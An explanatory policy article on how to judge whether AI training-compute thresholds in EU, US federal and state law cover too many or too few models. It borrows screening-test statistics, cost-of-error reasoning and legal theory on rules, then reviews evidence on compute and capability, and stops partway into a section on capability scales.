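# Evidence that an AI compute threshold covers too many models or too few

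## Compute thresholds and the two ways they can miss

A compute threshold is a legal rule that places duties on an AI model, or on the company that builds it, once the computation used to train the model passes a fixed amount. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have enacted such rules, and the United States federal government had one from October 2023 until January 2025. Lawmakers adopted these rules because they were worried about a small number of general-purpose models, which can write, code and reason across many subjects, and needed a way to identify them. The severe harms they had in mind were help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and a system escaping its developer's control.

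A count of arithmetic operations is an easily measured proxy for those harms, which are hard to measure. It can cover models that pose little danger and miss models that pose a lot. People who want a threshold moved usually argue that it does one or the other. The evidence they need depends on what the threshold counts and what purpose it serves in the law.

### What training compute is and how developers count it

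Training a model means using an enormous amount of data to adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A similar-looking unit, FLOP per second, measures how fast a chip works. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in a law and technology journal, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled, so a chip's FLOP per second corresponds to the car's speed. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, and going from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP is a tenfold increase.

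BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*, a law firm's summary of European guidance, describes two ways developers can estimate a model's total training compute. They can track how much they use their chips, or they can calculate from the model's design. Under the first method, 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of that speed for 90 days, perform about 3 × 10^25 operations. For the second method, a common rule of thumb for language models is six operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. By that rule, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the European threshold.

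Deciding what compute to include is harder than doing the multiplication, and *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports no agreed standard. Published estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run (the long first stage in which a model learns from broad data), leaving out earlier trial runs and later refinements. The EU's total also includes fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) and the compute a developer spends on generating artificial training data. The state laws count fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and other material modifications along with the original run, according to the texts in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. A model listed below a threshold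 in a public database can therefore exceed that threshold under the law.

Distillation makes it harder to count a model's compute. A developer distils a model by training a smaller one to imitate it, which takes far less compute than training from scratch. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the Commission includes the compute that went into the original model when deciding whether the smaller one counts as general-purpose. The first version of New York's law also covered distilled models, but the March 2026 amendments dropped that language, according to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. A company could plausibly arrive at different totals for the same small model under the EU and New York rules.

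### Why legislators chose it

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested in September 2024, has the fullest comparison of compute with other possible thresholds. A law could instead use a developer's size, a model's measured abilities or its number of users. The report compares such options by when each quantity can be measured, how hard it is to measure and whether outsiders can check it.

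The main advantage of compute as a threshold is timing. Developers budget for compute, so they know roughly how much they will use before training starts, whereas they can't test a model's abilities until it exists or count its users until it is on the market. EU and California law both use this early knowledge. The EU article reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *General-purpose AI models* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition for systemic risk or learning that it will meet it. California's definition includes a developer that has only started a training run, if it intends to use enough compute. Some duties, such as handling training data with care, do little good if the developer learns that they applied only after release.

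Compute is also a single number, and Bommasani and colleagues call the methods for measuring it fairly authoritative. They contrast several kinds of threshold from other fields. The most instructive is the American limit on lead in children's products, because lead is itself the hazard and a laboratory can measure it. No test yet measures dangerous AI capabilities with the same authority, and their report treats which evaluations deserve trust as an open question.

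Outsiders can check a developer's compute figure only to a degree. Companies that run data centres can see how much computation a customer uses, so a third party with access to the facilities could in principle confirm the figure. An outside laboratory can repeat a capability test on a released model without that access. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier New York rule on AI as a warning that a law may have little effect when companies alone decide whether it covers them.

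Another advantage of a compute threshold is that it exempts universities and small firms almost automatically, because training runs near these thresholds cost many millions of dollars. More compute has also generally gone with better performance, though how closely the two are related is a separate empirical question.

None of these merits determines where the threshold should be set, and Maldonado sees no strong technical basis for the figures in use. When President Biden's order introduced the 10^26 threshold in 2023, no model on the market had crossed it. The first to do so was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025. The EU's threshold already covered the leading models when the EU adopted its law. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) dates the first model above it, OpenAI's GPT-4, to March 2023.

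### The lines in law

| Law | Line (FLOP) | Main duties above the line | Does compute alone decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (these duties apply since August 2025) | 10^25 | Evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, ensure cybersecurity | No. Compute creates a presumption that the provider can contest, and the Commission can designate other models |
| California, SB 53 (signed September 2025) | 10^26 | All developers: transparency report for each new model, incident reports within 15 days. Large developers: published safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | For the basic duties, yes. The heavier ones also require annual revenue above $500 million |
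| New York, RAISE Act (takes effect 1 January 2027) | 10^26 | Close to California's, with incident reports within 72 hours. Large developers also file an ownership disclosure and share the cost of administering the law | As in California |
| Illinois, SB 315 (takes effect 1 January 2027) | 10^26 | Close to California's, with incident reports within 72 hours. Large developers also pay for a yearly independent audit from 2028 | As in California |
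| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023, revoked January 2025) | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Report to the federal government on training, security and the results of safety tests | Yes |

The three states copied from one another, and McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* traces the Illinois figure to the revoked federal order. Illinois added an audit and is the first state to require one, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. New York's legislature first identified large developers by what they spent on compute, then replaced that test with California's revenue figure, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes.

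Europe and America each add a second test to the compute threshold. The European test concerns the model. A provider can try to show that a model above 10^25 FLOP is less capable than the most advanced ones, and the Commission can designate a model below that line based on criteria such as benchmark results or the number of business users. The European test can therefore correct errors in both directions. The American test is based on the developer's revenue and can only remove duties.

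A revenue test can exempt a developer from some duties even when its model exceeds the compute threshold. Suppose a start-up with little revenue trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. In California it must publish a basic transparency report and report serious incidents, but it need not publish a safety framework or summarise any assessment of catastrophic risk, however dangerous the model. In New York the statute's fines apply only to large developers. Lowering the compute threshold would change nothing for this company. Bommasani and colleagues had cautioned against ordinary measures of company size because small firms can build influential and risky models, and they gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. The California legislature still used revenue, but only in addition to compute and only for the heavier duties.

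The biology line in the federal order shows a gap of another sort. Models of DNA and protein sequences are usually far smaller than chatbots, so a single line at 10^26 would have passed over them, and the order set theirs a thousand times lower. The state laws did not keep it. They cover only foundation models, which by definition learn from broad data and produce general output, so a specialised biology model probably falls outside them whatever its training compute. (The EU also uses the figure 10^23, but for a different purpose. In the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* it helps to decide whether a model is general-purpose at all.)

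### Too many models, or too few

A threshold is over-inclusive if it covers models that do not pose the danger the law is aimed at, and under-inclusive if it leaves out models that do.

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations, using dated methods and poor data. The model writes passable marketing copy but fails every test of biological or hacking skill. All three state laws would still treat it as a frontier model, so the threshold is over-inclusive for a law about catastrophes. Now suppose a second company uses 10^24 operations to distil a leading model into a small one that keeps most of the original's skill at breaking into computer systems. The small model falls below every state threshold by a factor of a hundred, so the threshold is also under-inclusive.

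A compute threshold can cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones at the same time, so critics who say it covers too many models and critics who say it covers too few may both be right. Raising the threshold might exempt some harmless models, but it would also exempt any dangerous models between the old line and the new one. Lowering it to catch more dangerous models would bring in a great many harmless ones. Reducing both errors at once requires a better proxy than compute or a second test. Anyone trying to prove a threshold wrong also has to decide how many errors of each kind a law should accept.

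The two errors also cause different kinds of harm. Maldonado says over-inclusion imposes a compliance burden on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk, and blurs the line between an exceptional regime and an ordinary one. Under-inclusion exempts a risky system from the rules lawmakers wrote for it.

### The frontier and the danger

Legislators have aimed these laws at two different dangers, and a threshold can suit one but not the other.

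Rijo quotes a definition of each kind. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls a model "frontier" if it outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. A model can lose that status without changing, when newer models overtake it. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and co-authors, instead defined frontier models by dangerous capabilities that could be enough to threaten public safety severely. Being overtaken doesn't affect whether a model meets this definition. A model that could help somebody build a weapon in 2025 can still do so in 2027, unless defences have improved.

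SB 53 addresses both models at the frontier and models that pose catastrophic risk, and its legislators seem to have known that these can differ. In AGORA's copy of the statute, one finding describes tracking the frontier of AI research while sparing smaller companies behind it. Another states that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". The legislature accepted, for now, that its threshold might miss some dangerous models. The yearly review of the definitions is tied to the frontier, since the California Department of Technology must advise on keeping "frontier model" matched to the models at the frontier of development.

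If testers found a dangerous model trained with 10^25 operations, that would be strong evidence that a threshold of 10^26 is a poor marker of danger, and it would give the legislature a reason to pass the further law it foresaw. It would not show that the threshold is a poor marker of the frontier, because the model may be well behind the leading ones.

The same finding about a model below the European threshold would be more direct evidence against that threshold. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, but recital 111, one of the Act's explanatory passages, also calls for thresholds to be strong predictors of systemic risk (in the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) acknowledges that some models below the threshold may pose such risks too, for example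 because of very wide use or scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through long tasks. The Commission's power to designate models is meant for cases like these.

The confusion can also run in the other direction. Maldonado objects that a threshold set to cover a handful of systems will soon cover many more. That is a good objection if the threshold is meant to identify frontier models, because hundreds of models cannot all be at the frontier. But if it is meant to identify dangerous models, the count alone doesn't show that it covers too many, since many models may have become dangerous. Maldonado's own account of over-inclusion is based on catastrophic risk, so testing it would require knowing what the additional models can do.

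### A filter or a verdict

The harm from a misplaced threshold also depends on what happens to the models above it. A threshold may only select models for closer examination, with the developers' duties depending on the results, or it may impose those duties directly. If it only triggers an examination, the developer of a harmless model above the threshold has nothing more to do after a round of tests or a report. If it imposes the duties directly, that developer must meet all of them for as long as the law applies to the model.

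False alarms (harmless models above the line) are therefore more acceptable when the threshold serves as a filter, and lawmakers can set it lower. This doesn't make misses more acceptable, because a dangerous model below the threshold never reaches the examination that would have exposed it.

In a June 2025 report, Bommasani and colleagues advise against using training compute as the only test, and conclude that compute thresholds, if lawmakers use them at all, "may function best when used as an initial filter". This is mainly because compute is a poor proxy. Models for text, images and video need very different amounts of it, and better methods keep lowering the amount that a given ability requires. Training compute also does not measure how widely people adopt a model, and it leaves out the growing share of computation that models use while answering. Commenters on the draft report disagreed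 about how much weight compute should carry, but all who addressed the issue acknowledged that compute has significant flaws. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* is more favorable to compute but reaches the same conclusion, calling a threshold "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny".

The weakness of the filter view is that it needs a second stage. The California report favors risk evaluations and observed impact for that stage, calling both promising. It also acknowledges that nobody has settled which evaluations to trust, and that the developer of an open model, which anyone can download and run, may not know how people use it. If the second stage cannot tell a dangerous model from a harmless one, the compute threshold alone still determines which models are covered.

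Executive Order 14110 came closest to using its threshold purely as a filter, since developers of models above it had to report but faced no restrictions on the models themselves. The EU's threshold is also a filter, but the duties apply by default unless the provider shows that its model does not belong in the regulated category. Much of what the state laws require is itself an examination, although they resemble verdicts in offering no exemption for a model that turns out to be harmless. A large developer must set out its own capability thresholds, explain how it assesses its models against them, and describe the protections it applies in response to the results. The compute threshold therefore determines which developers must assess their models, and the results determine most of what else they must do.

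A false alarm in California therefore places a fairly light burden on the company. It has to write documents and run tests, which the leading developers were already doing voluntarily, and a system card (the report that many developers publish with a new model) satisfies the transparency duty if it contains the required information. The burden will be heavier for a large developer in Illinois, which must also undergo a yearly audit. A law that required a licence before training could use the same threshold and impose a far heavier burden, and its critics could fairly ask for much better evidence that the threshold was in the right place.

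## What a claim that a threshold is wrong has to prove

A compute threshold works much like a medical screening test. Doctors use a cheap blood test to measure prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein, and recommend a biopsy only to men whose level is above a cut-off such as 4 nanograms per millilitre. The biopsy is the reference standard, the independent test that establishes who has cancer. For AI models, training compute corresponds to the PSA level, and a thorough test for dangerous capabilities would be the reference standard. Medical researchers have worked out how to judge a cut-off and how studies of cut-offs can mislead, and most of what they learned applies to compute.

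*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the European and federal American thresholds assume, without verification, that the line meaningfully separates high-risk systems from lower-risk ones. Verifying this would mean counting the lower-risk systems above the line and the high-risk systems below it. The following example uses invented numbers, but a real claim would need actual figures for the same quantities.

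### Counting the errors

Suppose developers have released 200 general-purpose models, and a perfect examination would find 10 of them dangerous. Twelve models used more than 10^26 FLOP, and 7 of those are dangerous. Sixty used more than 10^25 FLOP, and 9 of those are dangerous.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Models covered | Dangerous models caught | Misses | False alarms | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
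|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 12 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 70% | 97% | 58% |
| 10^25 | 60 | 9 | 1 | 51 | 90% | 73% | 15% |

Sensitivity is the share of dangerous models that the threshold covers, and specificity is the share of harmless models that it does not cover. Positive predictive value is the share of covered models that are dangerous.

Quoting only one of these figures can make almost any threshold look good. A law that covered all 200 models would have a sensitivity of 100%. A law that covered only the three largest models would have a positive predictive value of 100% if all three were dangerous, but it would miss the other seven dangerous models. *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, a medical teaching text, warns readers about studies that highlight sensitivity or specificity alone for this reason. *TRACE* (2026) gives the same warning about guardrail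 models, which screen text for unsafe content and can look precise by flagging very little.

Positive predictive value also falls when dangerous models are rarer, even if the test's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. If only 1 of the 200 models were dangerous, a threshold with the sensitivity and specificity of the 10^25 threshold would cover about 54 models to find it. Most positives are false alarms in any screening for something rare, so a low positive predictive value is weak evidence that the threshold is in the wrong place.

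A curve can show the errors at every possible threshold. The horizontal axis shows the share of harmless models covered (false alarms), and the vertical axis shows the share of dangerous models missed. The curve starts at the top left, with a threshold so high that the law covers no models. As the threshold falls, the curve passes through 3% false alarms and 30% misses at 10^26, then 27% and 10% at 10^25. It ends at the bottom right, where the law covers every model. Textbooks usually flip the vertical axis to show sensitivity, the share of dangerous models covered, and call this a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. If compute had nothing to do with danger, the curve would be close to a diagonal. The better compute predicts danger, the closer the curve comes to the bottom left corner, where both errors are zero.

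Changing the threshold moves the law along this curve but doesn't change the curve's shape. Evidence that compute predicts danger poorly concerns that shape, and it doesn't show whether 10^25 or 10^26 is the better threshold.

*AI Security Literacy* (2026) describes a scam filter that shows the trade-off. The filter gives each text message a score, and its designers tested it on 1,673 messages. With a cut-off of 0.7, it raised 2 false alarms and missed 36 scams. Lowering the cut-off to 0.3 raised false alarms to 15 and reduced missed scams to 18. Which cut-off is better depends on how much worse it is to fall for a scam than to lose a genuine message.

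### What each error costs

In the invented example, lowering the line from 10^26 to 10^25 catches 2 more dangerous models and adds 46 false alarms. That is 23 false alarms for each extra catch, so the lower line is better only if

cost of a miss ÷ cost of a false alarm > 46 ÷ 2 = 23.

Someone who thinks a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm should want the lower threshold, and someone who thinks it is 10 times as bad should want the higher one, even if they agree on every number in the table. The error rates alone would settle the choice only if the 48 models between the two thresholds were all harmless or all dangerous, which is unlikely across a tenfold range of compute.

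Those 48 models are also the only ones that matter to the choice between the lines, because either line would cover the 12 largest. Of the 48, 96% are harmless. A critic of the 10^25 line who says that 85% of the models it covers are harmless is right, but understates the case against it.

Some researchers choose a cut-off by formula, but using a formula can still mean assuming how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026), a paper on classifiers that flag harmful text, uses two formulas. The first, the Youden index, picks the cut-off with the largest sum of sensitivity and specificity. Here that is 10^26, with 167 points against 163. But the index gives the 10 dangerous models as a group the same weight as the 190 harmless ones, which amounts to assuming that a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. The second formula picks the highest cut-off that misses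 nothing in the data. Suppose the tenth dangerous model used just over 10^24 FLOP and 150 models used at least as much. Catching it would add 89 false alarms, so using this formula means assuming that a miss is at least 89 times as bad as a false alarm.

People who use the same test for different purposes may reasonably want different cut-offs. *DACTYL* (2025), a study of software that detects AI-written text, aimed to minimise false positives. It noted that a company collecting text to train a language model might accept many false positives to keep AI-written material out.

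For a compute threshold, the cost of a miss is the harm that the law's duties would have prevented, minus the cost of complying. Suppose a dangerous model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to a disaster worth $10 billion, and the duties would cut that chance by a fifth. Missing the model then costs about $2 million on average. If a false alarm costs $50,000, the ratio is 40 and the lower line is worthwhile, but if a false alarm costs $100,000, the ratio is only 20 and it isn't. If the duties wouldn't reduce the danger at all, a miss costs nothing, even when the model is very dangerous.

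The harm from covering a model unnecessarily depends on what the law requires of its developer, and claims about actual compliance costs need separate evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that requiring developers to register large systems often has little downside, while rules that stop companies deploying certain models need careful cost-benefit analysis. Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that, other things being equal, stricter requirements call for a higher threshold. So 10^25 could be the right threshold for a duty to notify the government but the wrong one for a yearly audit of the same models. Evidence that a threshold is too low for one duty does not prove that it is too low for the others.

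### The models nobody examines

Filling in the table in the example requires examining all 200 models. Suppose a regulator examines only the 12 models above 10^26. It finds 7 dangerous models and no misses, so the measured sensitivity is 7 out of 7, or 100%. The true figure is 70%, because 3 other dangerous models are below the line. The measured figure would be 100% wherever the legislature had put the line, as long as at least one dangerous model was above it.

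Medical researchers call this verification bias, as Begg and Greenes did in 1983. Patients usually go on to the definitive examination if their screening test is positive, but not if it is negative. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* recounts that Greenes and Begg reviewed 145 studies from 1976 to 1980 and found that 26% had the bias without the researchers recognising it. A later review of 112 studies in major medical journals found verification bias in 54%.

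Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example in which 500 people have a scan and 100 of them have abnormal results. Seventy-five of those 100 agree to a biopsy, which finds disease in 50. Of the 400 people with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, which finds disease in 5. Among the people who had biopsies, the scan's sensitivity is 91% (50 of 55) and its specificity is 58%.

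Begg and Greenes's correction applies the disease rate among the biopsied people in each group to the whole group. Two-thirds of the biopsies after an abnormal scan found disease, so about 67 of the 100 people with abnormal scans probably have it. One in eight of the biopsies after a normal scan found disease, which implies 50 cases among the 400 people with normal scans. The scan therefore caught 67 of 117 cases, a sensitivity of 57%, which is well below the uncorrected figure. Its specificity rises to 91%.

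The correction depends on a few cases. If the 40 biopsies after normal scans had found 2 cases instead of 5, the corrected sensitivity would have been 77%. It would have been 87% with 1 case and 100% with none. Cronin and Vickers found a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% without observing any misses. One miss would have lowered it to 70%. In their simulations, a screening study of 5,000 people with 10% verified was about as precise as a fully verified study of 100.

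AI regulators would have the same trouble. Suppose a regulator in the invented example tests all 12 models above 10^26 and a random 20 of the 188 below it. There is a 71% chance that the 20 include none of the 3 dangerous ones, in which case the regulator would report a sensitivity of 100%. If the 20 included one, the regulator would estimate that the threshold misses about 9 dangerous models and report a sensitivity of 43%. Neither estimate is near the true 70%. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the three, the regulator would have to test 119 of the smaller models.

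Testers could do better by choosing the smaller models that look most capable, but the simple correction would then fail because it assumes that only the screening result affected which models were examined. Testers would need to record how they chose the models and adjust the estimate to account for it.

Testing the small models less thoroughly creates another bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of blood clots in the lung in which 131 patients had normal or nearly normal scans. Only 57 of them received the definitive examination, and the researchers used a different reference standard for the other 74. A weaker check on people who test negative makes a test look more accurate than it is, because some of the cases it missed go undetected. The AI equivalent would be months of expert testing for models above the threshold and a quick automated benchmark for those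 below.

Verification bias distorts evidence of over-inclusion much less than evidence of under-inclusion. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that predictive values stay unbiased when the screening result alone determines who gets the definitive examination. The regulator who tested only the 12 largest models would therefore correctly find that 5 were harmless. The law may itself have produced the test results needed to judge a proposal to raise a threshold, since it already covers the models in question, but it did not require tests of the models that a lower threshold would add.

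### What a complete claim contains

A complete claim that a threshold is in the wrong place, whichever side has to supply it, needs:

- the purpose of the law
- a reference standard for danger
- a sample of models from both sides of the line
- the error rates, with their uncertainty
- the cost of each kind of error
- a comparison with a feasible alternative, either another line or another proxy

A threshold's purpose determines what counts as an error. Heim and Koessler put the choice of risk first among the questions policymakers have to answer, ahead of which models could pose it, what to measure, where to set the threshold and what to require. A small model that gives biased hiring advice may do real harm, but leaving it out is not an error if the law is meant to prevent catastrophes.

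The reference standard is probably the hardest part to supply. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), no major regulatory framework has specified in measurable terms how much risk is acceptable, so a critic can't borrow the government's definition. The standard also has to be independent of compute. If assessors rate a model as dangerous partly because it is large, the threshold will seem more accurate than it is. As Heim and Koessler note, proving that a model lacks a capability is difficult, so some models that pass an examination will be dangerous anyway.

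Bommasani and colleagues observe that most risks vary continuously while thresholds draw sharp boundaries. Any reference standard that sorts models into dangerous and harmless also draws a sharp boundary. Suppose a stricter standard counted only 5 of the 10 models as dangerous, and all 5 were above 10^26. The higher threshold would then catch every dangerous model, and lowering it would catch no more. If a claim that the threshold is wrong holds under one reasonable definition of danger and fails under another, it depends on the choice of definition.

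Error rates from one sample may not hold for another. In *DACTYL*, one text detector wrongly flagged 1.9% of human-written texts at a cut-off that the researchers derived from their own test data. At the same cut-off, it wrongly flagged 93% of the human-written texts in a different collection. A regulator who measured a threshold's errors on 2024 models would have to show that the results still applied to 2026 models.

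Developers may also have good reason to keep a training run just under a threshold of 10^26 operations, whereas patients have no reason to keep a PSA reading just under 4. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four techniques, identified by the researchers Pistillo and Villalobos, that can give a model frontier capabilities without crossing a training threshold. They include fine-tuning a smaller model and using extra compute when the model answers. A threshold's sensitivity may therefore be lower after a law takes effect than earlier measurements suggest.

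The break-even ratio of 23 came from finding 2 dangerous models among 48. If testers had found 1, the ratio would have been 47, and if they had found 4, it would have been 11. If we treat the 48 as a sample of the models that developers will go on producing in that range, the 95% confidence interval for the share that are dangerous runs from about 0.5% to 14%, so the break-even ratio could be anywhere from about 6 to almost 200. This uncertainty doesn't change the conclusion for a claimant who thinks a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, but it could for one who thinks a miss is 30 times as bad, because the true break-even ratio may be above or below 30.

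Finally, anyone who claims that a threshold is wrong has to show that an available alternative would do better. If a proxy produces fewer misses and fewer false alarms, it is better however serious each kind of error is. Suppose a test of hacking and biology skills flagged 12 of the 200 models, 9 of them dangerous. It would produce 1 miss and 3 false alarms, compared with 3 misses and 5 false alarms for the 10^26 threshold.

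The alternative must also be available by the time the legal duties apply. Heim and Koessler regard capability tests and risk estimates as better proxies than compute, but they would still use compute as the first filter because the others are much harder to measure and not available early enough. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier systems by performance, as those no more than a year behind the state of the art. That definition may suit an audit of a finished model, but not duties that apply during training.

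### A single counterexample

Public arguments about thresholds often begin with one striking model. Suppose researchers find that a model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP gives substantial help with a cyberattack. If their test is sound, they have proved that the 10^26 FLOP threshold misses at least one dangerous model.

Finding one dangerous model below the line does not prove that the line should be lowered. The model is one of the 3 misses that the calculation in the table already allowed for. To cover it, the legislature would also have to cover every other model above 4 × 10^25, and the discovery does not show how many of those are dangerous. Likewise, one harmless model above the line does not prove that the line should be raised. Where officials can designate a single model, as the European Commission can, they can deal with a counterexample without moving the line for everyone.

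A counterexample deserves more weight if the developer used a cheap method that any competent team could copy, because there will probably be more such models. It is then evidence about the threshold's error rate as well as about one case. A model that owes its abilities to an unusual private dataset is weaker evidence about the error rate. A sufficiently dangerous model might also justify a lower threshold by itself, if missing it would do more harm than all the extra false alarms together, but the claimant still has to count the false alarms to make that comparison.

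### Why every rule errs

*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019) says that a legal definition must not be over-inclusive or under-inclusive. No numerical threshold could meet that requirement if it were read strictly. But the paper allows that different ways of testing whether a law is proportionate may lead to different readings of over-inclusiveness, which makes the requirement a matter of degree.

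The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, explains why the errors are unavoidable. A rule is a generalisation that serves a purpose. A minimum driving age of sixteen is meant to keep irresponsible drivers off the road, though some fifteen-year-olds would drive well and some adults drive badly. It is a rule because officials apply it even in those cases. An official who set the age aside whenever it gave the wrong answer would be deciding each case on its merits, with the number as a rough guide. DeCew, reviewing *Playing by the Rules* (1991), the book in which Schauer developed this account, notes that Schauer does not consider rules defective for being over- or under-inclusive. Counterexamples raise the question of whether to keep the rule or revise it.

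Schauer compares the errors a rule produces with the errors officials would make if they were free to depart from it, since officials misjudge cases too. He considers the rule's errors tolerable when their expected harm (how often they occur times how bad they are) is less than that of the officials' mistakes.

In the invented example, suppose a miss does 23 times as much harm as a false alarm. The 10^26 threshold, with 3 misses and 5 false alarms, then does 74 units of harm. If a panel of experts judged each of the 200 models and was right about 95% of the dangerous ones and 95% of the harmless ones, the expected harm would be only 21 units, and the threshold would be hard to defend. If the panel was right about only 75% of each group, the expected harm would be 105 units, and the threshold would be better. So a critic who wants case-by-case judgment has to produce evidence about the judges'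 accuracy as well as the threshold's.

Schauer also notes that the two kinds of correction seem to give officials different amounts of power. Letting a well-behaved guide dog into a restaurant despite a "no dogs" rule seems modest. Extending the rule to bears and pigs seems bolder, because the official is then imposing a restriction that isn't in the rule. He warns that this impression depends on whether one thinks it is worse for officials to act wrongly or to fail to act. European law permits both kinds of correction.

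Judging every case also costs money. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares rules, whose content is settled before people act, with standards, whose content officials settle afterwards. "More than 10^26 FLOP" is a rule, and "poses a severe risk to public safety" is a standard. Rules usually cost more to create, but standards cost more for people to interpret when deciding what to do and more for officials to apply. A legislature creates a rule once, whereas someone has to apply a standard to every model, so the case for a rule gets stronger as the number of models grows. An agency might be able to judge a dozen models a year on their merits, but it would struggle with several hundred.

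Kaplow treats how detailed a law is as a separate choice from whether it is a rule or a standard. For example, the federal order set a separate threshold for biology models, which made the order more detailed, but that threshold was as much a rule as the general one. Evidence that a threshold misses one identifiable kind of model may therefore support adding a second threshold for that kind without changing the general one.

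## Correlation between training compute and capability

Few models below the legal thresholds have been thoroughly tested for danger, so people who argue about thresholds tend to ask the easier question of whether models trained with more compute score higher on general tests of ability. They do over the whole history of language models, but the correlation is much less certain among models near 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, where a change in the law would matter.

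### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 that more training compute lowers a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it has not seen, and that models with lower loss tend to be more capable. They also argued that more capable models carry more risk, because people can misuse them for more purposes and come to depend on them more.

The first step, from training compute to loss, has the best evidence. Researchers train a family of models with the same design, changing only the size and the amount of data, and plot loss against compute. The points fall close to a smooth curve, known as a scaling law. Heim and Koessler relied on this earlier work and collected no new data.

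Scaling laws describe models trained with the same recipe, but a legal threshold applies to models trained with different recipes. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can add as much capability as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Two models with the same pre-training compute could therefore differ in capability as much as if one had used ten times as much compute as the other, which is the gap between the European and American thresholds.

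They nevertheless advised regulators to count only pre-training compute. Scaling laws describe that stage, and fine-tuning at the time usually added about 1% to the total and rarely more than 14%. That advice is less sound now that developers have made reinforcement learning a major part of training.

Erben, Negele and colleagues, including Heim, revisited the question in *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. They still considered compute the best available predictor of a model's capabilities before release, but wrote that its correlation with capability had weakened because models had begun to use more computation while answering and developers were training them on text written by other models. They had little data on these newer methods. Apart from the Chinese company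 DeepSeek, no developer of reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) had explained in detail how it divided its compute, so the study drew partly on informal conversations with company employees. They added that they would probably have given different advice a year earlier.

Their recommendation relies on a weaker link between compute and capability than the 2024 argument did. They would use a threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models at a given time, not to track a fixed level of capability over the years. This only requires that, among models of roughly the same date, ranking by compute roughly matches ranking by capability. A correlation across all years doesn't show whether the rankings match within such a group.

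### Hooker's objection

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argued that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too fast, for a fixed threshold to work. Her main data came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. She compared larger models submitted over two years with each day's best model under 13 billion parameters, and found that more and more of the larger models scored below the best small one. For example, Llama-3 8B easily beat Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B beat BLOOM 176B despite having only 4.5% as many parameters.

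These comparisons understate how informative compute is. Training compute depends on the amount of training data as well as the number of parameters, and developers often train small models on far more text. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon 180B was trained on about 3.5 trillion. At six operations per parameter per token, Llama-3 8B took about 7 × 10^23 operations and Falcon 180B took about 4 × 10^24. Falcon had 22 times as many parameters but used only about five times the compute, and it was also the older model.

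Comparing the best small model with every large one is also a biased test of whether size matters. If hundreds of teams submit small models, the best of those models will beat some badly made large ones even if size strongly affects capability. Llama-3 8B and Falcon 180B also both used much less compute than the European threshold, so this evidence does not cover models near it.

Hooker's broader argument has held up better. She pointed out that no government had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over a higher or lower number. She also noted that larger models tend to produce more toxic text and memorise more of their training data, but these effects appear far below either threshold and so don't justify either one. She proposed a threshold that adjusts each year to cover a set percentage of new models, along with an index of several performance measures. Her prediction that the relationship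 between compute and capability would keep changing fits what OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed two years later.

### Measuring capability on one scale

To correlate compute with capability, researchers need a single capability score for models tested on different benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Most benchmarks are useful only for a while, because early models all score near zero and a few years later the leading ones all score near 100%.

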